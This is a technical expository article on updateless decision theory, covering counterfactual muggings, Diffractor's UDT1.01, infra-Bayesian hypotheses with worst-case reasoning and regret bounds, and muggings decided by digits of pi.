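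Demski imagines a critic who objects that anyone who restricts the prior must explain why reality fits the same restriction. Without that explanation, the critic says, they are "simply advising people to be delusional". Demski concedes, for now, that the one-coin mugging and Lizard World could really happen. He still thinks the assumption is worth studying, and gives two reasons in a footnote.

One argument for assuming a limit on how much situations can depend on each other is that it resembles the no-traps assumptions of learning theory. Theorists assume there are no traps so that they can study how agents learn, although nobody believes the universe has none. They could assume there are no endless entanglements for the same purpose.

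This justifies a theorem that assumes entanglements are bounded, and Diffractor's definitions suggest what form such a theorem might take. But the critic's complaint is about what the agent believes. An assumption's usefulness in a proof gives the agent no evidence about its world, so it does not justify giving the one-coin mugging a probability of zero.

The two assumptions also differ in the harm they can do when false. An explorer who assumes there are no traps may die in one. An agent that rules out the one-coin mugging only misses the payouts on heads, and it saves money on tails.

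Demski also defends the assumption by pointing out that entanglements are subjective. An agent pays Omega because it believes that Omega's simulation matches what it would really have done. Demski suspects that a bounded agent can concretely believe in only finitely many such correlations at any time, so some versions of UDT for bounded agents might satisfy the assumption without special design.

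Dependence between situations is hard to limit because one belief can cover infinitely many cases. "Omega simulates me every week" is a short sentence, and a bounded agent can believe it. If the prior could only list separate correlations, say for the first thousand weeks, UDT would stop paying in the one-coin game after the list ran out. But it would also stop paying when Omega used fresh coins, where it should keep paying. To help with Demski's question, a limit on the agent's beliefs would have to exclude an endless link to one old coin while allowing an endless series of links to new ones, and limiting the number of correlations does not do this.

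Influence measures also miss some dependencies between situations. They measure how actions change the probabilities of observations, and Diffractor's utility function depends only on the observations in one completed history. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes "nosy neighbor" hypotheses about an agent's values, under which the agent cares directly about what happens in other possible worlds. An action can matter greatly to such an agent without changing the probability of any observation elsewhere.

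### The Surprise Game

Local affineness was also supposed to make UDT easier to compute. If the agent could judge each action separately, it could follow UDT 1.0 instead of comparing whole policies. Diffractor shows with a small example, the Surprise Game, that affine probabilities are not enough for this.

The agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if it catches the monster unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared. The monster's chance of being prepared equals p, the agent's own chance of fighting. Both the chance of a fight and the chance of a prepared monster are affine in p, but the agent's expected utility multiplies them:

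(1 − p) × ½ + p × (1 − p) = ½ + ½p − p².

Always taking the safe reward gives 0.5 and always fighting gives 0. The best policy is to fight with probability 1/4, which gives an expected utility of 9/16. The value of fighting depends on how often the agent fights, so the agent can't evaluate the action without an estimate of its policy. In more complex versions, the best action in one situation depends on the policy in others, and UDT 1.0 can go wrong even though the environment is locally affine.

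Diffractor therefore aims for a good policy that the agent can reach by small improvements, rather than the best policy. The agent estimates its own policy and works out which action would raise expected utility if taken slightly more often. In the Surprise Game, the slope of expected utility is ½ − 2p, so fighting slightly more often helps when p is below one quarter and hurts when p is above it.

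The agent then takes the recommended action without randomizing. If it believes it fights less than a quarter of the time, it fights, and if it believes it fights more than that, it takes the safe reward. Diffractor would get these beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a market in which simple programs bet on them. Programs that predict the agent's behavior badly lose money, so the agent's belief should settle close to one quarter, and it should end up fighting about a quarter of the time.

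The procedure can stop at a policy that no small change improves, such as pressing red both times in the button game. Diffractor accepts such failures but expects them to be uncommon when there are very many situations to adjust, because gradient methods tend to work well in practice on problems with many dimensions.

### The UDT1.01 algorithm

UDT1.01 applies this idea to an agent that also has to work out how its actions affect other situations, and whose beliefs about this change as it thinks. Its main difficulty is deciding which version of the agent to trust. The algorithm uses different beliefs for different kinds of effect:

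| Effect of the action | Whose beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On its own future | Its present beliefs |
| On its own past, through someone's prediction | Those of the past self that thought the action would affect it |
| On other branches | Those of the latest past self that did not yet know which branch would occur |

Another term corrects for cases where an earlier self expected its later self to judge badly because the later self would overlook an advantage of committing early.

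None of these terms is an absolute rule. The effects on the agent's own future can outweigh a commitment if they turn out to be far more important than an earlier self foresaw. In Diffractor's example, an agent that now has to save the world need not keep a promise that made sense when one life was at stake.

The one-coin mugging shows why UDT1.01 still needs a limit on influence. Whether the agent is in its first week or its thousandth, the latest self that did not know the result of the toss is the one just before the toss. If that self thought every future payment mattered equally, UDT1.01 would keep recommending payment, just as UDT does.

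Logical inductors do not provide such a limit. The fifth post of *UDT1.01* explains that traders can push the price of a statement to an extreme while betting very little money on it. A trader can therefore claim that a great many situations strongly influence expected utility, and lose almost nothing if it is wrong. The agent may then follow plans based on those claims forever.

Diffractor suggests setting influence by auction. A trader would have to stake a large sum to claim that a situation matters, and would learn only the next day whether it gets the money back. A trader that made large claims about every situation on the same day would go broke. This seems likely to limit the one-coin mugging too, because no trader with finite money could back equally large claims about every future week at once. Diffractor has not worked out how to build such an auction, but expects this to be tedious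 rather than impossible.

Apart from the muggings, a practical reason to want influence to fade is that an agent's early beliefs about the distant future are unavoidably poor. A trader that corrects prices far into the future has to wait a long time for its money, and can't correct anything else in the meantime. The same post concludes that influence should decay fast enough for a much later self to ignore the earliest selves and consult a more recent one.

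In March 2024, Diffractor announced a series of ten posts, with the algorithm planned for the eighth, but the series index lists five. Those posts report that whatever mixture of decision procedures an agent uses after a given history, adding a little UDT1.01 improves the mixture at least as much as adding a little of any competitor. Diffractor describes the assumptions behind this result as worryingly strong and says that he could not simply use a logical inductor to supply the beliefs. The published posts do not prove that UDT1.01, or any other version of UDT, satisfies the limit condition under a broad prior.

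## Replacing the single prior with sets of environments

Influence measures keep UDT's single prior and restrict the worlds it may contain. Infra-Bayesianism, which Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy had earlier proposed in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), changes the hypotheses instead. Each hypothesis is a set of environments, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility in the worst environment of the set.

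### Hypotheses that leave things open

Hutter's theorem and most results like it assume that the true environment is in the agent's prior. An agent that is part of a larger world can't hold an exact model of that world, but it may still learn some regularity in it. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of an infinite string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others follow no computable rule. A Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities to the other bits, and nothing guarantees that those probabilities will be accurate. An infra-Bayesian agent can instead consider the set of all distributions under which every second bit is zero, which leaves the other bits unconstrained.

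The value of a policy π under such a hypothesis H is

V(π, H) = min over e in H of E[ u | π, e ].

Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of drawing a red ball lies between 0.3 and 0.45. A ticket that pays $100 on red is worth $30 to it, and a ticket that pays $100 on any other color is worth $55.

*A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism* presents the minimum as the choice of a malevolent deity called Murphy, who knows the agent's whole policy from the beginning but has to obey some law. Each hypothesis is a guess about that law. The agent still has a prior, which now gives each set H a weight w(H), and it maximizes

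Σ w(H) × V(π, H), summed over all hypotheses H.

Kosoy treats predictors as a special case of worlds too complex to model. If Omega can predict the agent, the agent can't also predict Omega without a paradox of self-reference. The agent therefore needs hypotheses that leave Omega's prediction open.

### Two environments for one predictor

These sets contain ordinary environments, but Murphy sees the policy before choosing among them, so the policy can affect which environment the agent faces. To represent a predictor, Diffractor and Kosoy include one environment for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an unbounded reward, which they call Nirvana.

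Counterfactual mugging needs two environments:

- **Omega predicts payment.** Heads brings $10,000. On tails, paying costs $100 and refusing brings the unbounded reward.
- **Omega predicts refusal.** Heads brings nothing. On tails, refusing costs nothing and paying brings the unbounded reward.

| Policy | Omega predicts payment | Omega predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 | unbounded | $4,950 |
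| Refuse | unbounded | $0 | $0 |

Murphy never picks a wrong prediction, because that would give the agent an even chance of unbounded reward. The worst case is therefore a correct prediction, so the agent pays.

The agent believes in a reward that nobody will ever hand out. Kosoy defends this belief by arguing that Omega predicts correctly, so the agent never observes anything that contradicts it. She and Diffractor later found a version without the reward, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the agent treats a wrong prediction as impossible.

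A finite reward N can be enough. If Omega expects a paying agent to refuse, the agent gets N on tails and nothing on heads, an average of N/2, so Murphy prefers the correct prediction once N exceeds $9,900. If the coin landed tails only 1 percent of the time, N would have to exceed $989,900. Because the required reward grows as tails becomes less likely, *Belief functions and decision theory*, a later post in the same series, uses infinite reward, although finite reward makes the mathematics neater and ties it more closely to learning theory.

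*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* uses a bounded version that measures outcomes as losses between 0 and 1. A wrong prediction removes probability from the total, which in effect counts as zero loss. In counterfactual mugging, zero loss is as good as winning $10,000, just above the $9,900 threshold. The agent pays here too, because the worst-case loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing.

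### An update that keeps the other branch

Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent conditions each environment on this in the usual way. The worst case is now −$100 for paying, if Omega predicted payment, and $0 for refusing, if Omega predicted refusal. The agent therefore refuses, although it originally planned to pay.

Diffractor and Kosoy avoid this by attaching two numbers to each environment when the agent updates. The first, p, is the probability of reaching the present situation in that environment. The second, b, is the expected utility from the cases where the agent does not reach it. The value of a continuation is p times its expected utility from here on, plus b.

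| After tails | p | b | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts payment | ½ | $5,000 | −$50 + $5,000 = $4,950 | unbounded |
| Omega predicts refusal | ½ | $0 | unbounded | $0 |

The worst cases are again $4,950 and $0, so the agent pays after seeing tails. (The full rule also rescales these values, which doesn't affect the choice.)

An agent that plans for the worst case needs this bookkeeping even without a predictor. In an example from the introduction to the series, an agent sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, and on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent should clearly say "tails" on tails. If it also says "tails" on heads, it averages 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second. If it says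 "heads" on heads, it averages 1 and 0.25, so always saying "tails" has the better worst case. But if the agent sees heads and updates in the usual way, the worst case is 0 for either answer, and it no longer has a reason to say "tails". Setting b to 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second restores the original averages.

*Belief functions and decision theory* proves that the update is dynamically consistent. If a hypothesis meets the post's conditions, and the utility function and everything the agent would do outside a history h that it may reach are held fixed, the updated agent ranks any two continuations after h exactly as the original agent ranked the two complete policies. Unlike a Bayesian, the agent needs to know its utility function and its plans for the other branches to update. The post describes complete knowledge of those plans as a theoretical ideal that real agents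 don't meet. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* has since implemented planning with such an offset alongside the probabilities, for problems with finitely many outcomes.

The update lets an agent process evidence without abandoning UDT's choices, but it doesn't make those choices more responsive to evidence. In the one-coin mugging, the offset permanently includes the $5,000 a week from the heads branch, so the agent keeps paying. If Demski's Pₙ came from this update instead of ordinary conditioning, a UDT agent would trivially meet the learning criterion under any prior.

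### Pseudocausality

The encoding works only if a wrong prediction has some chance of being exposed. In Newcomb's problem, Omega offers two boxes. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only B, and nothing otherwise. The agent's choice exposes any wrong prediction, so an infra-Bayesian agent takes only B and gets the $1 million.

In a version with transparent boxes, Omega fills B only if it predicts that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only B when it is full. But Murphy can choose the environment in which Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both. B is then empty, so the agent never gets the chance to prove Omega wrong. It gets at most $1,000 whatever it would have done with a full box, so worst-case reasoning gives it no reason to prefer the best policy.

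Pseudocausality is the condition that excludes such cases. A problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π∗ with this property:

*If every outcome that can occur under a policy π is compatible with the actions of π∗, then π is optimal too.*

In other words, any policy worse than π∗ must sometimes lead to a situation where π∗ would act differently. The transparent game fails this condition. Always taking both boxes leads to an empty B and $1,000. An optimal policy is to take both boxes when B is empty and only B when it is full. The two policies differ only when B is full, which never happens to someone who always takes both boxes. Counterfactual mugging meets the condition because someone who would refuse still faces Omega's request half the time.

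*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* finds that several other predictor problems qualify. One is XOR blackmail, in which a house has a 1 percent chance of termites that would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict the owner's response sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't pay. A policy of refusing is better, losing $10,000 on average rather than $10,990, and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. The transparent game also qualifies if Omega instead leaves B empty only when it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty.

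A little noise is enough to admit the excluded version. Suppose Omega fills B by mistake 1 percent of the time when it expects the agent to take both boxes. An agent who would take only B on seeing it full can then expose a wrong prediction whenever B is filled by mistake. In a single game, Murphy's wrong prediction still has a 99 percent chance of going unexposed. Over 1,000 games, the chance that the agent never exposes one is about 0.004 percent.

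The post's main theorem concerns games that repeat in episodes of a fixed length. It assumes finitely many possible observations, losses between 0 and 1, and a predictor whose behavior in each episode depends only on the agent's policy for that episode. If such a problem is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss in the encoded game approaches the lowest loss in the original as the discount factor approaches 1. Policies that become optimal for the encoded game in this limit also become optimal for the original. The proof works because every wrong prediction that hurts the agent has at least some fixed chance of being exposed, so Murphy would almost certainly run into a contradiction if it made such predictions in many episodes.

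Diffractor and Kosoy can also represent the excluded problems by treating a situation of probability zero as possible but infinitely unlikely. Murphy then avoids even this chance of Nirvana. However, under this approach the hypothesis no longer corresponds to a set of ordinary environments.

### Which classes an agent can learn

All of these examples give the agent the right hypothesis from the start. *Belief functions and decision theory* admits that this is "cheating, in a sense", and says the much more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior can learn a decision problem by facing it repeatedly. Demski asked nearly the same question about UDT four years later.

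The regret of a policy on a hypothesis is the gap between its worst-case value and that of the best policy for the hypothesis:

R(π, H) = max over ρ of V(ρ, H) − V(π, H).

Let utility be a discounted average of rewards with discount factor γ. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there is a policy for each γ such that the regret on every hypothesis in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The post proves an analogue of Hutter's theorem: if a class is learnable, an agent that is optimal for a prior giving weight to every hypothesis in the class learns it. Traps such as heaven and hell still make a class unlearnable.

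For specific rates one has to turn to Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. (Appel is Diffractor.) An agent plays T rounds. In each round it picks an action, makes an observation and earns a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns to each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations, and nature may pick any distribution from that set, taking the whole history into account. Regret is T times the best worst-case reward under the true hypothesis, minus what the agent expects to earn. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm satisfies

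regret ≤ 2T × D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here β bounds the total error of the agent's estimates, α bounds how much they overstate its rewards, and δ is the chance that either bound fails. D(ε) is roughly the reward per round that the agent may have to give up because it can't yet use its observations to distinguish the true hypothesis from its current estimate.

The estimates come from a prediction market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. The market sets its odds so that total wealth stays constant whatever happens. A true hypothesis would profit whenever the odds were far from its predictions, and since no bettor can win more than the total wealth, the odds can't stay far from them for long. Another bettor profits when the market overestimates rewards. With finitely many hypotheses and observations, β is at most ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of hypotheses. For a million hypotheses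 and a δ of 1 percent, this bound is about 19.

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm's regret on it grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Their bound implies that a class is learnable if D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T raised to some power below 1. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, the class is not learnable.

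They work out two cases, both with regret proportional to √T apart from logarithmic factors:

- **Robust linear bandits.** The allowed distributions depend on an unknown vector through linear equations. The bound grows in proportion to the dimension of the vector's space, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) grew with its square.
- **Robust Markov decision processes in episodes.** The current state and action determine a set of distributions over the next state and reward. With episodes of length H, S states, A actions and suitably bounded rewards, regret is of order √(H²S³AT). An earlier bound grew as T to the power two thirds.

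Their algorithms may take impractically long to run.

### Fresh coins and one coin

Muggings with fresh coins fit this framework if the "action" in each round is the agent's whole policy for the week, chosen before the toss. A hypothesis about Omega can then assign outcomes directly to policies, so it needs no wrong predictions or unbounded rewards. (The result on Markov decision processes doesn't cover Omega, since nature there reacts only to actions the agent actually takes.)

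Suppose the visitor must be either Omega or the No-mega who tosses coins. The earlier policy of paying until the first heads and then following the result has zero regret against Omega. Against No-mega, its regret over the agent's whole life averages $10,100, because the agent misses $10,000 on the first heads and makes an average of one $100 payment before that.

Sets let the agent handle visitors it can't model exactly. Suppose one hypothesis is that the visitor keeps its promise to paying agents at least 80 percent of the time, by a rule that may change from week to week. Paying is then worth at least

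½ × 0.8 × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $3,950 a week.

If this hypothesis is true, an agent with low regret will come to average at least about $3,950 without ever learning the rule. Such agents exist for every class of hypotheses of this form. When there are two policies to choose from each week and payoffs are bounded, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits, where an opponent sets the rewards, have regret of order √T over T weeks. The better policy's worst-case average holds in each week separately, so nearly matching that policy's average payoff is enough.

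One-coin muggings do not fit Appel and Kosoy's framework. Nature in that framework may respond to the actual history and this week's policy, but not to what the agent would do after a different history. In a one-coin mugging, the week 5 payout in the heads branch depends on what the agent would do after four weeks of tails. One could treat the agent's entire life as a single round, but then T is 1 and the bounds are useless. If the agent runs a low-regret algorithm anyway and the coin has landed tails, it learns that refusing leaves it $100 better off each week and comes to refuse, much like an agent that follows Eventual Learning.

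The broader theory in *Belief functions and decision theory* allows hypotheses about one coin. It requires only that changes to the policy at very late times have little effect on what happens now. In repeated Newcomb games, Omega may base its decision to fill the box on the agent's next 100 choices, but not on whether the agent will take one box forever. The one-coin mugging meets this condition because each week's payout depends only on the agent's action that week in the other branch.

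But being able to state the hypothesis doesn't make it learnable alongside others. Suppose the class has only two hypotheses, that Omega tossed the coin and that No-mega did. On tails, the agent never finds out which visitor it faces. Let x be the discounted share of weeks in which the agent pays. Its regret per week is $4,950 × (1 − x) on the first hypothesis and $5,050 × x on the second. For any x, at least one of these is about $2,500 or more, however patient the agent is, so the class isn't learnable. A class containing only Omega's version is learnable, but only because the agent has nothing to find out.

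The same test applies to Lizard World. Suppose the lizards give a weekly reward to agents that would refuse the first ten muggings on Earth. An agent can refuse ten times and then start paying, and as it becomes more patient, its regret vanishes on Earth and in Lizard World. If the lizards instead require refusal forever, a single payment loses all their rewards, while never paying costs $4,950 a week on Earth, so the class is unlearnable. If they also start giving rewards in the first week, their rule violates the condition on late changes as well.

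### The price of the worst case

The gains come partly from a more modest goal. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) points out that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than competing with the best hypothesis in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy have a good reason to choose the easier goal, because the usual standard in adversarial reinforcement learning, the best action in hindsight, can force regret that grows exponentially with episode length. But if the visitor in the example above always keeps its promise and the agent has no sharper hypothesis, the guarantee is still $3,950, not $4,950.

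Worst-case reasoning also changes what the agent wants. The agent with the urn values its two tickets at $30 and $55, although together they pay exactly $100. Suppose that in a one-off mugging, the agent puts Omega and the coin-tossing No-mega in the same set. Paying is worth −$50 at worst and refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. It does so even if everything it knows suggests that No-mega is extremely rare, because the set doesn't include weights for how likely each one is. A UDT agent would pay Omega as long as its prior made Omega slightly more likely than No-mega.

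The agent could instead treat Omega and No-mega as separate hypotheses, each with its own weight. It would then pay for the same reason as UDT, but its choice would again depend on those weights, and learning through the consistent update wouldn't remove that dependence. A heavily weighted Lizard World would influence its choice just as it influences UDT's.

*Belief functions and decision theory* translates any set of policy-dependent environments into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, provided the influence of late policy changes fades at some common rate in all of them. The best policies under that hypothesis are those with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. If the set contains a single environment, this is UDT. Demski's question is about that case, with the whole prior as the one environment, so the worst case is just the expected utility under that prior. Showing that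 an agent can learn a rich class of muggings by guarding against the worst environment in each set would therefore not show that some prior lets an agent learn them by maximizing expected utility.

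## Muggings decided by mathematical facts

In the muggings so far, Omega's coin could have landed the other way, so a prior could give some weight to each result. Omega can also use a digit of π to decide whether to ask for money or hand it out. Only one value of the digit is possible, but an agent that hasn't calculated it can be just as unsure of it as of a coin flip.

### A digit in place of the coin

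In a digit-of-pi mugging, which some writers call a counterlogical mugging, Omega picks a digit of pi that neither it nor the agent knows, such as the trillionth. Omega commits to ask the agent for $100 if the digit is even, and to pay the agent $10,000 if the digit is odd, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. Omega then works out that the digit is even and asks for the $100.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer running a known program. Someone may be unsure of its output because they haven't seen its input, which might come from a coin toss, or because they haven't worked out what the program does, such as finding the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π. They can settle the second kind of uncertainty by thinking, but must observe something to settle the first.

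Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the trillionth digit is even, arithmetic guarantees it, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure that the digit is even as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. Its prior gives the odd branch a probability of zero, so paying has an expected value of −$100, and UDT decides not to pay before it observes anything.

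A broader prior over environments doesn't help. A universal prior includes a program in which Omega computes the trillionth digit of π and acts on it, but in that program Omega asks for the money every time. The prior also includes programs in which Omega miscalculates or tosses a coin instead, and in some of these Omega pays out. However, the weight of each program depends on its length, not on how unsure the agent is about π.

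The argument for paying depends on what the agent's designer knows when choosing its decision algorithm. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a version by Wei Dai in which the designer must make that choice before the digit can be calculated, although the agent will be able to calculate it after hearing the offer. If the designer considers odd and even equally likely, the expected payoffs are the same as for a coin flip, so the designer wants the agent to pay even if it has a proof that the digit is even.

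*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that such an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't do the calculation. The agent would pay in the mugging but would still calculate the digit if someone offered it an ordinary bet. Building this agent requires a prior that treats mathematical facts as uncertain.

### Logical inductors

Logical inductors, which Diffractor would use in UDT1.01, can represent this kind of uncertainty. They are betting markets where a share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. A slow process proves theorems, while traders bet on statements it hasn't reached yet. A market counts as a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. If the digits of π are hard to predict,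 the price of "the nth digit is 7" settles near 10 cents for large n, because a trader could profit from any lasting departure.

An agent with these beliefs can give "the trillionth digit is even" a probability of about one half. Once it calculates that the digit is even, that probability goes to 1 and the agent refuses to pay. UDT would return to the earlier probabilities, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor has no Bayesian prior to return to. Its later probabilities come from further trading, not from conditioning its first ones on what it has learned.

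*Universal Inductors* proposed a variant that looks more like a Bayesian prior. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that is given no theorems and whose beliefs at every stage form a probability distribution over infinite bit strings. If each bit stands for a mathematical statement, conditioning the distribution on the theorems of arithmetic gives a logical inductor for arithmetic, by a theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues. Mathematical facts would then work like observations, and the distribution before conditioning could serve as P₀.

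### Diffractor's doubts

Diffractor analyzed how an agent with such a prior handles a digit-of-pi mugging. The agent uses the limit of a universal inductor, which is the set of beliefs the inductor would reach after unlimited computation. The agent has seen the first n binary digits of π, and Omega bases the mugging on a much later digit.

Let q be the probability the limit gives to the entire binary expansion of π, and qₙ the probability it gives to the first n digits. A short program generates the expansion, so q is positive. Given the first n digits, the probability that all the remaining digits follow π is q / qₙ. This approaches 1 as n grows, because qₙ falls toward q. An agent that has seen enough of π is therefore almost certain of the distant digit without having observed it.

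Let r be the probability that the agent gives to the true value of that digit. With the usual stakes, if the true value is the one on which Omega asks for money, a policy of paying is worth

(1 − r) × $10,000 − r × $100,

which is negative once r exceeds 100/101. The agent then refuses. If the true value is the one on which Omega hands out money, the same policy is worth almost $10,000, so the agent adopts it and collects. Diffractor considers this the best possible result, since the agent never pays for the sake of an impossible world and still gets the reward whenever the reward is real.

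This seems too easy. Omega must work out what the agent would do if the digit were different to decide whether to hand out the money. In that impossible world, the agent's own calculation of the digit would presumably come out differently too, so the agent would notice nothing wrong. Diffractor replies that the market includes traders who calculate π in many ways, including some who use algorithms nobody has invented yet, work on encrypted numbers, or keep checking themselves for errors. To fool all of them, Omega would have to change other facts connected with the digit, then facts connected with those, until it had changed all of mathematics. Diffractor concludes that the question of what the agent would do has no well-defined answer.

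Omega could change only the most obvious calculations of the digit. But suppose the reward is real, and most of one agent's traders calculate π in ways Omega overlooks, while another agent's traders use the obvious methods. In Omega's altered simulation, the first agent still believes the true digit, so it is willing to pay, and in reality it gets the reward. The second believes the false digit, refuses to pay and gets nothing. Diffractor calls this an unfair problem because Omega is tampering with the agents' beliefs and rewarding one of them for how it calculates.

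*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* traces the failure to the prior. A universal inductor's prior represents uncertainty about which theory its bits describe, but a mugging decided by a digit of π requires uncertainty about what a computation will output. A string that matches π for many digits and then differs usually needs a longer program than π does, so the prior gives it little weight.

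One commenter objected that a logical inductor cannot predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently. The objection is correct for every finite stage of the market, and a bounded agent only has a finite stage. Diffractor's calculation uses the limit, so it describes an agent that in effect already knows the digit. The calculation shows that the limit of a universal inductor is the wrong prior for this problem, but not that a less knowledgeable agent should refuse to pay.

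Another commenter described a mugging in which Omega doesn't have to alter any mathematics. Suppose that nobody can learn anything about the parity of the 10¹⁰th digit of π in 10⁵ steps of computation, but that anyone can calculate it in 10¹⁰⁰. While everyone is still limited to 10⁵ steps, Omega estimates the probability p that the agent will later pay $1 if the digit is odd. Once everyone can do the longer calculation, Omega asks for $1 if the digit is odd, and pays $10 with probability p if it is even. At the start, a policy of paying is worth

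½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50

if Omega predicts it correctly. Omega only has to make an estimate before it knows the digit, and people make estimates like that all the time. This seems a good answer to the charge that such muggings make no sense. The agent still needs a prior that gives the digit even odds.

### Updating on what Omega holds fixed

Diffractor also gives a reason not to be updateless about everything. Omega will pay the agent $2 if a bit is 1, provided that the agent would hand over $1 if the bit were 0. Beforehand, the agent may look at a second bit, which has even odds and matches the first 75 percent of the time. An agent that always pays earns

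½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50

on average. An agent that looks, and is willing to pay only if the second bit is 1, earns

½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

Looking helps because Omega keeps the second bit fixed when it asks what the agent would have done. If Omega instead imagined a world where that bit was different too, the agent might do better to choose its policy without looking. Diffractor generally advises updating on everything that stays the same in Omega's reasoning, then choosing a policy for what varies.

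On this advice, an agent can refuse a mugging that depends on the third digit of π, which Omega must have known all along, and pay in one that depends on a digit Omega couldn't have known when it made its commitment. But the agent has to find out what Omega knew and held fixed, which also takes thought.

### The cost of consulting a prior

Even if someone wrote down a prior with sensible odds for every digit, the agent would still have to calculate what that prior recommends. Diffractor counts the results of such calculations as observations, because they are data that affect what the agent does.

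He calls an observation plannable if the agent can write down in advance how to respond to it. A UDT policy gives responses to plannable observations, such as "if the coin lands tails, pay". But to choose the policy, the agent needs estimates of expected utility, of how its decisions affect other situations and of what it is likely to do in them. It learns these estimates by thinking, and different estimates would have led to a different policy. They are unplanned observations because the policy contains no instructions for responding to them.

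The agent could try to plan for these too. The agent in the earlier example makes ten decisions and receives one of two observations between each decision and the next, so its policy covers 1,023 situations. If each observation comes with the answer to a yes-or-no calculation, there are four combinations at each step, and the policy has to cover 349,525 situations. If the calculation instead has a hundred possible answers, the policy has to cover about 5 × 10²⁰.

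To choose a policy for the larger set of situations, the agent must estimate how its actions in each situation affect the others. For example, it must estimate how an action would affect expected utility in a world where it had estimated that effect at 0.03, and how this relates to a world where it had estimated −0.02. These estimates are also observations the agent hasn't planned for, so planning for them enlarges the problem again, and the process never ends.

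In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes a related size problem. To plan a response to every set of beliefs it might later reach, an agent must be able to represent all of them within its present beliefs. If the later beliefs are as large as the present ones or larger, they may not fit. Adopting the new beliefs when the agent reaches them can take fewer resources.

These difficulties affect what the question about the prior means for a bounded agent. The learning criterion lists the agent's observations and assumes the agent can consult P₀ without any computation. If the agent's estimate of what P₀ recommends changes as it thinks, one also has to decide which estimate it should follow.

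### Which facts to update on

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes a trade-off in letting future actions depend on new information. An agent that does this more can respond better to its situation, but it can also become easier for others to exploit. Three ways of dividing mathematical from physical facts handle this trade-off differently. The table shows what each implies when the digits turn out to be even.

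| Approach | Same digit every week | New digit every week | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update on computations only | Refuses once it has calculated the digit | Refuses whenever it has calculated the digit | Rewards on odd digits |
| Stay updateless about both | Pays forever | Pays | $100 a week to a world it knows is impossible |
| Keep the prior about physics, learn mathematics | Eventually refuses | Pays | Rewards that depend on a digit it has long since learned |

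#### Update on computations only

Under the first approach, the agent still pays when Omega tosses a physical coin, but it acts on anything it has calculated. A defender argues that this approach never discourages clear thinking, and that muggings based on mathematics are probably rare. The agent could also handle some of them by committing in advance, for instance by building another agent that will pay. A critic replies that the agent would have to choose its commitments before thinking much about anything, so they might be bad ones.

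The claim about clear thinking isn't quite right for these muggings. Before calculating the trillionth digit, the agent expects to gain $4,950 from being willing to pay. If it knows that calculating the digit could make it refuse, it has a reason not to calculate it.

The critic also doubts that there is a sharp line between computations and observations. The defender thinks one can draw it at the agent's input channel and count whatever comes through as an observation. This works, but it has the odd consequence that the agent pays if Omega tells it the digit is even, since that is an observation, and refuses if it computes the digit itself.

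Repetition doesn't solve the problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that chooses between rewards of 5 and 10 in every round. Each time, the agent knows a new random bit that a powerful predictor doesn't know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large extra reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when the bit is 0. But taking the 5 when the bit is 0 only reduces the agent's reward, and by the time the bit is 1, the agent can't change what it would have done on a 0. So it learns to take the 10 in both cases and never gets the extra reward.

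#### Stay updateless about both

An agent that follows its early beliefs about mathematics as well as physics avoids this loss, but it needs early beliefs about questions it has never considered. *UDT1.01* proposes storing them as an algorithm that the agent can query later. The algorithm's running time is limited in proportion to the length of the question. This allows about 12 units for the trillionth digit of π and 15 for the quadrillionth, far too little to calculate either, so the agent pays. If Omega asks instead whether 206,892,346 is even, the algorithm computes the answer immediately and the agent keeps its money.

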